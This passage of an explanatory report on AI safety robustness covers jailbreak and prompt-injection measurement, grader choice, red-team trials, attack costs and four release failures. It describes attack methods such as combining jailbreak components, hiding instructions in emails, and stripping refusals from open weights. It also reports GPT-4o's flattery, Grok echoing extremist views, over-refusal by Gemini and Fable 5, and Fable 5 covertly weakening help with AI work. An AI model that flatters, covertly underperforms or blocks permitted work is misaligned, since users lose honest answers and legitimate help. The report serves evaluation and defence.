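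### Graders and attempts

The choice of grader can change an attack success rate more than a new release does. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight kinds of attack on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. For attacks written in less common languages, a grader that looked for typical refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases as successes, or 96.0 percent. A language model told to judge whether the answer was specific and convincing counted four, or 2.7 percent. These attacks ranked first of the eight with the first grader and last with the second. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

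Huang and colleagues tested several graders against human labels on 330 answers from GPT-4o mini. After they removed all answers with obvious refusal phrases, only about 22 percent of the rest were real jailbreaks. One published grader found no jailbreaks but still agreed with the human labels 78 percent of the time, because most of the answers were harmless. Another caught nearly every real jailbreak but mislabeled so many harmless answers as jailbreaks that it agreed only 29 percent of the time. The team's own grader agreed 97 percent of the time.

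A poor grader distorts comparisons between releases less when researchers use it for all of them, because its errors may affect every model alike. But the errors may differ if newer models answer in a different style. For example, a grader that searches for refusal phrases could count GPT-5's safe partial answers as jailbreaks. It could also count real jailbreaks as refusals. Franco read a sample of unanimously confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth opened with refusing, defensive or educational language before supplying the harmful material.

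The way answers are graded can also change a conclusion about progress. In the first version of the Gemma study, Mitra counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. By that measure, attacks from other generations worked on Gemma 3 about 45 percent of the time, which suggested that old attacks remained largely effective. When Mitra required the answer to be harmful, the rate dropped to between 4.5 and 6.7 percent. The generations ranked the same under both definitions, so the setback in Gemma 3 does not depend on how success is defined. The rates for single subjects are less reliable, because a larger grading model labeled as harmful only 34 of the 46 answers that the original grader had, and only half of those about copyright.

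Franco's ranking depends partly on how many of the five judges had to find an answer harmful. Fable 5 did best whether the threshold was one judge or all five. Fable 5.1 did worst when at least three had to agree, but Opus 4.8 did slightly worse when one or two were enough. It is therefore safer to conclude that Fable 5.1 was weaker than Fable 5 than that it was weaker than Opus 4.8.

The number of attempts can matter just as much. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues found that the first of two attacks succeeded on 32 percent of requests and the second on 64 percent. When they gave the first attack more attempts and the second fewer, the rates were 66 and 16 percent. They also changed how the second attack searched, so the number of attempts may not be the only cause. In another experiment, they gave Llama 2 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. None succeeded on a single try. After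 100 tries each, half had succeeded at least once according to the stricter grader, and 42 percent according to an informal reading.

A researcher who gave an old model one attempt and its successor a hundred could thus report a severe decline in robustness between two equally robust models. Nguyen's own figures are only illustrations, since the team did not repeat the whole experiment and claims no statistical significance. *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), adds that a single success rate does not show whether an attack works consistently. Two attacks with the same rate may also exploit different weaknesses and need different fixes.

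### Where old attacks have faded

Old attacks are much less effective against the leading developers' newer models, a finding that is consistent across tests despite their differences in images, refusals and grading. Huang's results and the Astra test support it, as does Franco's test of a family of well-known disguises for harmful requests. Franco tried these disguises almost 47,000 times on each of two Claude models, and they succeeded in 0.17 percent of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent on Fable 5. The disguises did not change in response to refusals.

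Known attacks still work on some models, however. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models against a range of them. Across all eight, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1 percent for plain requests to 18.7 percent under attack. For the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, it rose by about 21 percentage points. The test covered few models at a single point in time, but it suggests that fixes at the leading companies do not automatically protect users of smaller models.

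Three of the larger models in the same test gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations, including grading errors. Another is that the models had learned to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, whatever it asks for. A model that had learned this would score well on a fixed test but remain open to the same request in an unfamiliar form, and it could also refuse harmless prompts. MLCommons keeps its exact attacks private, partly so that developers can't tune their models to them.

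Progress between releases is uneven, even within one company, and an average across subjects can hide changes in opposite directions. Under adaptive search, about half as many attacks on child-safety topics succeeded against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, but the success rate for crime and economic harm rose from 2.9 to 11.3 percent. Cybercrime attacks worked 83 percent of the time on Gemma 3 and almost never on Gemma 4, but more than half of the attacks seeking misinformation still worked on the newer model. To find out whether its latest repairs lasted, a developer therefore has to search for new attacks on every release and report the results by subject.

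## Jailbreaks and prompt injection under persistent attackers

Fixed tests allow one attempt or a set number of attempts against each model, but a real attacker can keep going. Someone who wants help with a weapon can spend a week trying, dropping the approaches that fail and refining the ones that nearly work. With enough persistence, attackers have broken most models, so it is more useful to ask how much work a break takes than whether one is possible. Safe ratings work the same way. A TL-30 rating means that a safe withstood experts with power tools for 30 minutes.

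Making jailbreaks take more work protects people even if it doesn't stop every attacker. Anyone curious can manage a ten-minute jailbreak, but few people have the skill and patience for one that takes days. A longer attack also gives the developer more chances to notice the account and close it.

### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to break leading AI systems with their developers' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert seeking answers about biological misuse needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long. AISI had still broken every system it had tested, including these two.

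The fortyfold increase is encouraging, but it is based on one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI names neither system and does not say whether the same company made both. If different companies made them, part of the gap may reflect differences between the companies rather than progress over time. Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, that some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

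The two times also measure different kinds of work. The expert found and applied an existing public attack to the older system, but AISI had to develop a new attack for the newer one. Closing off known attacks is a real improvement, but until the developer blocked the new attack, anyone who learned of it could use it in much less than seven hours. AISI reports its attacks to developers so they can block them.

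Davies, whose team at AISI carries out the attacks, calls time a rough measure and says the team came up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. If the team had improved by the time it faced the newer system, the fortyfold figure understates how much harder that system was to break. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

AISI's researchers attribute the gain mainly to effort and investment. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the models' resistance to attacks in a public competition. Models with higher scores were slightly more resistant, but the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Some people had expected greater capability alone to make models more resistant, since a smarter model should be better at recognizing misuse. A more capable model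 may even be easier to attack if the classifiers that monitor it haven't kept up.

A comparison within a single model is more persuasive because it holds capability constant. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Davies attributes the difference to the work companies have put into preventing a few kinds of misuse. That may not be the whole explanation, since AISI also notes that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend without blocking legitimate work. But if companies' effort matters most, they have to keep working on robustness with every release and can't count on a more capable model being more robust.

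### Trials of safeguard classifiers

AISI saw its largest gains after companies added layers of protection, including Anthropic's safeguard classifiers. Anthropic tested the first version, a prototype, by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it. Graders compared answers with lists of what a useful answer would contain, so vague replies did not count. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use.

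In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try for about a week to make a less restrictive version answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. This second trial had more participants, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but some of the prototype's strength probably came from refusing so many requests.

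The successor, from January 2026, refuses far fewer harmless requests than either. Cunningham and colleagues report that human red-teamers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours, with operational support from HackerOne, which runs programs for finding security flaws. No attack drew answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. That result is better than the public trial's, but the red-teamers spent fewer than half as many hours searching. AISI, its US counterpart and the research nonprofit FAR.AI also attacked various versions.

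Hours in these trials aren't comparable to hours in AISI's test. People in a crowd of several hundred repeat much of each other's work, and many are less skilled than AISI's staff, so seven hours from an expert may well accomplish more than 700 from a crowd.

By summer 2026, Anthropic was using similar filters against hacking. It asked several outside firms to attack the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5, mostly by testing Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards. Trajectory Labs found a jailbreak that got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The firm had developed the attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It spent roughly five more days using a published technique but found no universal jailbreak. Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed.

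Anthropic also ran an automated attacker. It completed most of its hacking tasks against Opus 4.6, which had no blocking cyber safeguards, and against Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which did, but only 5 percent against Fable 5. Some of this gain came from accepting false alarms, since Anthropic says it prioritized making the filters comprehensive and hard to evade and would work on false alarms after launch.

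### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI measures the attacker's work in dollars, which allows comparisons between companies. For the first edition of its *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 components of known jailbreaks, most of them from public sources, and combined them automatically. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The harmful requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in one of these five domains.

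| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

(Results from the week of July 13, 2026. Costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.)

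The cost of finding a jailbreak varies more than a hundredfold between models that were on the market at the same time, so an attacker who can't jailbreak Fable 5 can switch to Grok. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that a universal jailbreak for hacking alone cost $24 to find on Grok 4.5. The technical report gives $58 as the cost of finding a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and even the expert's choices produced no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology. The report therefore doesn't support the announcement's claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain.

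The zeros for Sol and Fable 5 don't rule out a universal jailbreak. If 0.3 percent of all combinations worked on a model, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5 percent of the time. The components can form more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3 percent would be over 300,000 working jailbreaks. The true number could also be zero. Because FAR.AI's search found nothing, the $14,000 is probably the least an attacker would have to spend on this kind of search, and the real cost could be far higher.

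The bound applies only to this kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack in response to the model's answers, although they consider these methods powerful. A skilled attacker who uses them might spend less than $14,000. Franco's adaptive search, described earlier, got harmful answers from Fable 5 in 5 percent of attempts, but getting a harmful answer to one request is a much smaller success than finding a universal jailbreak.

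The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Team members labeled 600 attempts by hand and found that the automated graders had missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the harmless answers. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 63 and zero.

FAR.AI also tested four of the companies' earlier models, at least in part, but the results are of little use for judging progress at Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either, so their successors could not improve on that count. The expert's choices included ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had as many as its predecessor or more, and random search found more overall. Grok's developer, xAI, most likely strengthened the defenses for biology and little else, which fits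 AISI's view that robustness appears where a company works on it. Timm and colleagues likewise credit the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defenses, beginning with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and ChatGPT Agent that July.

The multi-turn test on which GPT-6 Astra outdid earlier models includes adaptive attackers from OpenAI's internal red-teaming exercises. They probe the model, read its answers and change their strategy during the conversation. OpenAI scores an answer by whether it could meaningfully help someone do harm, and plots how well the model resists as the number of attempts grows. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training, but an outsider might try something they don't.

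A high refusal rate may not stop an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 12 tries to get a harmful answer from Astra, and between two and three to get one from Sol. That is roughly five times as much work, but 12 tries would still take an afternoon at most. OpenAI therefore relies on classifiers and account monitoring as well as the model's own refusals.

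### Prompt injection within 15 attempts

To use prompt injection, an attacker only has to leave hidden instructions where someone's agent will read them, without ever interacting with the model directly. Putting the same text in many emails takes almost no effort, so the risk over several attempts matters more than the risk from one.

The security company Gray Swan built the most widely used test of prompt injection with AISI, AISI's US counterpart and several model developers. In a public competition, people attacked agents in 28 scenarios that involved coding, using tools or operating a computer through its screen. They hid instructions meant to make the agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. The main score is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds,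 averaged over the scenarios.

| Older and newer model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Haiku 5.5 | 83.2 → 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | 5.5 → 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 → Opus 5.5 | 2.0 → 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8 → 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra, larger attack set | 27.0 → 8.5 |

(Percent, from Anthropic and OpenAI.)

Anthropic's models improved with each of these releases. Haiku had the largest drop, which shows that a small, cheap model can resist prompt injection well. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had theirs, so the test does not favor Claude in that respect. The improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is the least certain because the two figures come from rounds of testing two months apart.

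OpenAI's record is less steady. Sol was no better than GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI had trained the GPT-5.6 models on GPT-Red's attacks. The training produced no visible gain on outside attacks until Astra, whose rate on a later set of 1,810 attacks was less than a third of Sol's. OpenAI's internal test, which uses GPT-Red, shows a larger improvement, from 96.23 to 99.79 percent of indirect attacks resisted, or about one eighteenth as many failures. But that test uses the same approach as the training. The outside comparison also has a weakness, because OpenAI says the Astra version Gray Swan tested had its safeguards enabled and does not say the same of Sol.

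A change of attack set can shift a model's score considerably. Sol scored 20.0 percent on the earlier set and 27.0 percent on the later one. Comparing Astra's 8.5 percent on the later set with Sol's 20.0 would therefore understate the improvement, and comparing it directly with the Claude models' scores on the earlier set would also be a mistake.

### Why 15 attempts are not 15 times as dangerous

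The formula given earlier for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ for *k* attempts, overstates the risk here. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, so the formula gives a 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38 percent, chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, but Gray Swan measured 20.0 percent. The formula also overstates the risk for other models.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
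|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 15 | 38 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 15 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 10 | 38 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 100 | 99 | 63 |

(Percent. The Opus 4.5 figures come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.)

The gap arises because successes cluster in some scenarios. Suppose Sol were vulnerable in only six of the 28 scenarios, where each attempt had a 14.5 percent chance of success, and safe in the other 22. The average over all scenarios would still be 3.1 percent per attempt. Fifteen attempts would succeed about 90 percent of the time in the six weak scenarios, which gives an average of 19 percent across all 28, close to the measured figure. Raising the number of attempts to 100 would hardly change that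 average, because 15 attempts would already have succeeded in nearly all the weak scenarios. Real scenarios are unlikely to divide so neatly, but any variation in difficulty between them lowers the combined rate in the same way.

Clustering helps a developer, who can look for the weak scenarios and repair them, but not a user whose work falls into one of them. Haiku 5.5's overall rate of 7.1 percent combines 0.2 percent in coding, 4.0 percent in tool use and 24.4 percent in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. An attacker who can choose the target will go after the computer-operation tasks.

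### Attackers who adapt their injections

The 15 attempts in Gray Swan's benchmark come from a fixed collection, so they test how a model handles repeated attacks but not how it handles attackers who adapt. The collection dates from the first months of 2026, before Astra and Haiku 5.5 came out, so attackers could not tailor it to those models.

An adaptive attacker can succeed much more often. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03 percent of single attempts in a coding environment. On the fixed benchmark, only 0.5 percent of single attempts succeeded against the same model. The tasks differ, so adaptation does not explain the whole fourteenfold gap, but the gap is a reason not to treat the benchmark as a forecast of a determined attacker's success. Anthropic's additional safeguards cut the rate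 in the coding test to 2.09 percent.

Newer Claude models resist Shade much better. In tests where the model operates a computer, 2.50 percent of attempts succeeded against Fable 5, 0.18 percent against Opus 5, and 0.07 percent, or two out of 2,800, against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 therefore remained resistant to prompt injection even though it did worse against jailbreaks in Franco's test. Against Haiku 4.5, 58 percent of attempts succeeded in coding and 19 percent in computer use, while fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in either setting. But Gray Swan had trained the attacker for the Haiku test against earlier Claude models, which again favors the newer one.

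For browser agents, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. Like FAR.AI's zero results, this limits how high the vulnerability rate is likely to be but does not prove immunity. If 2 percent of all browser tasks were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain no vulnerable task about 7 percent of the time.

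OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Security expert Bruce Schneier takes a similar view in a blog post about Anthropic's figures, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected that the paper Schneier cites is about jailbreaks and does not prove that prevention is impossible. The reader granted that it may always be possible to confuse today's models, because they take in trusted and untrusted text as one stream, but thought that a different architecture might separate the two. The measurements fit a problem that developers can make steadily rarer, but they can't settle whether developers can ever eliminate it.

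### Models that anyone can download

Most of this work does little to protect open-weight models. A user who has the weights can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any accompanying classifier, and the developer can't fix a jailbreak in copies it no longer controls. AISI found that safeguards on open-weight models failed very quickly compared with those on well-defended closed models. It mentions early evidence that removing hazardous material from the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, but says it is unclear how well this works in practice.

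Prompt injection is a partial exception, because the attacker who hides text in a web page does not control the model that reads it. Training an open model to resist such text could protect its users, but whoever runs the model would still have to add the filters that companies like Anthropic provide in their own products.

Open models also limit how long safeguards on closed models can keep a dangerous capability out of reach. AISI cites estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. Strong safeguards on the leading systems can delay access by that long, and AISI suggests using the time to prepare for when the capability becomes cheap and widely available.

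## Four fixes that overshot after release

Tests measure only the faults that somebody thought to test for, so when a correction goes wrong in an unforeseen way, the first evidence usually comes from users. The fullest record of such a failure is the history of that release. Between February 2024 and June 2026, four corrections went wrong so publicly that outsiders can roughly reconstruct what the developer changed, what its tests missed and how it repaired the damage.

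These histories show how a correction fails in use and how quickly a developer reverses it, but not how often corrections fail, because a correction that works gets no news coverage. For example, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and only one became notorious. Most of the evidence about causes comes from the companies, which have an interest in describing a fault as narrow and already fixed.

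### Gemini's images of people

Early image generators tended to draw the same kinds of people, so a user who asked for a picture of a surgeon might get ten white men. Google wanted to avoid this when it added image generation to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. He said the tuning was also meant to prevent violent or sexual images and pictures of real people.

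The tuning did not allow for prompts where variety is a mistake, such as "German soldiers in 1943," which leaves much less open about how people look than "a football team" does. Raghavan also said that the model had, over time, become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts altogether. He did not say what Google had tested before launch, but even a short list of historical prompts would probably have exposed the problem with variety.

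Users received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) also reports that the model apparently refused to draw white people. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted the model to refuse to draw any group.

About three weeks after the launch, Google switched off images of people. In a memo quoted by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai promised structural changes, better launch processes, and more robust evaluations and red-teaming. Six months later, in late August, Google's *New in Gemini* announced the feature's return with a new image model, Imagen 3, which the company had checked with improved test sets and red-teaming exercises. At first only paying customers could use it to draw people, and only in English. It would not produce photorealistic images of identifiable individuals or any images of minors.

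Google had no second scandal on that scale over false historical images. It deserves some credit, but nobody outside the company can tell which measure worked, because Google replaced the underlying model, improved its tests and limited what the new model would draw, all before the feature returned. Silicon UK's *Google Restarts Gemini AI’s Image Generation Of People* describes the original error as an overcorrection to long-standing concerns about racial bias. Those concerns remained. In December 2025 the Guardian asked a later Google image model, Nano Banana Pro, dozens of times for a volunteer helping children in Africa. With two exceptions, it drew a white woman surrounded by Black children.

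### GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5's coolness

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted the April 2025 update to make GPT-4o's default personality feel more intuitive and work better across a variety of tasks. One way to do that was to pay closer attention to what users liked.

OpenAI therefore added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

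Changes that look safe separately can do this when combined. Suppose the main training signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on users' approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the approval signal has a fifth of the total weight, the frank reply still wins, by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second signal with the same scores as the approval signal takes another fifth, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to push the model toward flattery. A developer who tested each change on its own would have seen the frank reply win both times.

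OpenAI's tests before launch did not catch the model's sycophancy. The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B results were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI judged them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just used as a reward in training. A model that had learned to please people was therefore likely to do well. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

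Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite their unease because the numbers were favorable, and later called this the wrong decision.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user reports about ChatGPT. In one, it praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. In another, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. A third user said that after an hour's conversation it insisted they were a messenger from God. Users often posted such responses because they were so extreme, so these reports do not show how often the model behaved this way.

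OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. On Sunday it changed the system prompt, which reduced the worst effects that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and this took about a day. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

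Three months later, researchers at Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its other fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. They also cited experts who feared that models would learn to flatter in ways that are harder to detect.

OpenAI's next major release drew the opposite complaint. The company launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Many users protested on Reddit and elsewhere that GPT-5 was curt and cold, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. A week later, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, adding small touches like "Good question", and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

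Some of the users who protested missed a familiar tone or had built working routines around the old model, and others disliked losing it without notice, so the protests don't prove that people wanted to be flattered. A model can be warm without agreeing with everything. But a developer that trains on these users' thumbs-up ratings has to work out which part of their approval is for warmth and which is for agreement. In November 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5.1 warmer by default.

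OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, though with hundreds of millions of users that could be several hundred thousand people. The model's excessive flattery in April 2025 had lasted less than a week, but OpenAI spent at least two more releases trying to find a tone that was friendly enough for users and frank enough for their own good.

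### Grok and the mainstream media

Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly through an account on the social network X. In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was parroting the legacy media after it told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016.

In early July, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. xAI's system prompt, published around that time, told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

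xAI's own explanation, which it posted on July 12, blames something else. The company said that an update to the software around the model had reactivated old instructions for the Grok account, which were live for about 16 hours. They told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the posts it was answering. According to xAI, this made Grok echo the extremist views of people in the conversation when it should have answered responsibly or declined.

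The old instructions and the new published ones encouraged similar behavior, so an outsider can't tell how much each contributed. xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims while dealing with the failure, which suggests it suspected that line had contributed too.

xAI's explanation described no test of the change before it went live. The company said the underlying language model was not at fault, and if so, a test of the model without these instructions would have found nothing. A useful test would have run the complete product, with its instructions, on the sort of hostile threads that are common on X. xAI had already had a warning. In May, Grok had begun to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI had blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and promised stricter review of such changes.

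On July 8, Grok praised Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked people with Jewish surnames to hatred of white people. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the account's text replies. It later said it had removed the old code and restructured the system to prevent further abuse.

The antisemitic posts stopped within a day, but the dispute over whose views Grok should reflect continued. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. The company changed the system prompt again, telling the model to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. In November 2025, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, among other compliments. Musk blamed manipulative prompts. xAI repeatedly corrected Grok by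 changing its instructions but did not always predict the effects.

### Claude Fable 5 and its filters

Anthropic, unlike the other three companies, predicted the main complaint about its release. It had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. To sell a model of that class to everyone, it needed filters that skilled attackers could not easily get around. It had also begun to doubt its older biology filters, which blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons.

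Claude Fable 5 went on sale on June 9 with much broader filters. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic blocked many requests it believed to be harmless so that an attacker who got slightly past a filter would still reach only harmless ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

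In its launch post, Anthropic said that the filters were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. As with the classifiers on Anthropic's earlier models, some users were affected heavily despite the low average. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later confirmed that the company had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked.

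Under one restriction, disclosed in its system card, Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened help with building frontier AI models without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes criticism from researchers, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, but customers could not tell whether it affected their own work. About a day after the launch, the company apologized and said it would make the restriction visible, but did not say it would lift it.

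The other filters annoyed people, as expected. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, wrote that they were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Then, three days after the release, the US government objected that the filters were too weak.

Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's cyber filters. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the version with fewer filters. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut down both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, recorded the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped just before 10 p.m.

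Before launch, teams inside and outside Anthropic had spent thousands of hours attacking the filters without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI had made some progress toward one. Anthropic had said publicly that people would find narrower bypasses, but it evidently had not expected that one of these would be enough to take the model off the market.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the administration feared that hostile actors could get past the safeguards and misuse the models. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method revealed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. In later tests, Anthropic found that every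 model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Willison quotes, read the report and agreed with Anthropic. The researchers had given Fable 5 insecure code, which it refused to review for security problems but agreed to fix. They then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argued that defenders need this kind of help, and that no developer could remove it without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic had shown her the report, though she said it was not paying her. The government's case is harder to assess because its order gave no technical details, but its alarm is understandable, since Anthropic had said that the model would be dangerous without its filters.

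Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. This addressed the complaint that the company's filters let too much through, but worsened the complaint that they blocked too much. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, about 18 days after the shutdown. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so the concern extended beyond Anthropic.

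Part of the trouble was that the two sides had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they let a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they work for, how little effort they take to use, and how easily others could find them. A technique that only reproduces what weaker models already do would score low on the first criterion, however widely it spread.

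Over the summer Anthropic loosened the filters. In August, with advice from outside experts, it rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier should block and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, Fable 5 handed over about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a less capable model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. The classifier now allows most questions about symptoms or laboratory results but still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists still can't use the model for much of their research. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but it did not publish how many the classifier misses.

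Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a further change in September, which was expected to reduce interruptions from the cyber filters by about 60 percent per Claude Code session. That figure overstates how much the filters themselves improved, because only some of the reduction came from greater precision. The rest came from a change of policy, under which Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in software but still not to write code that exploits them.

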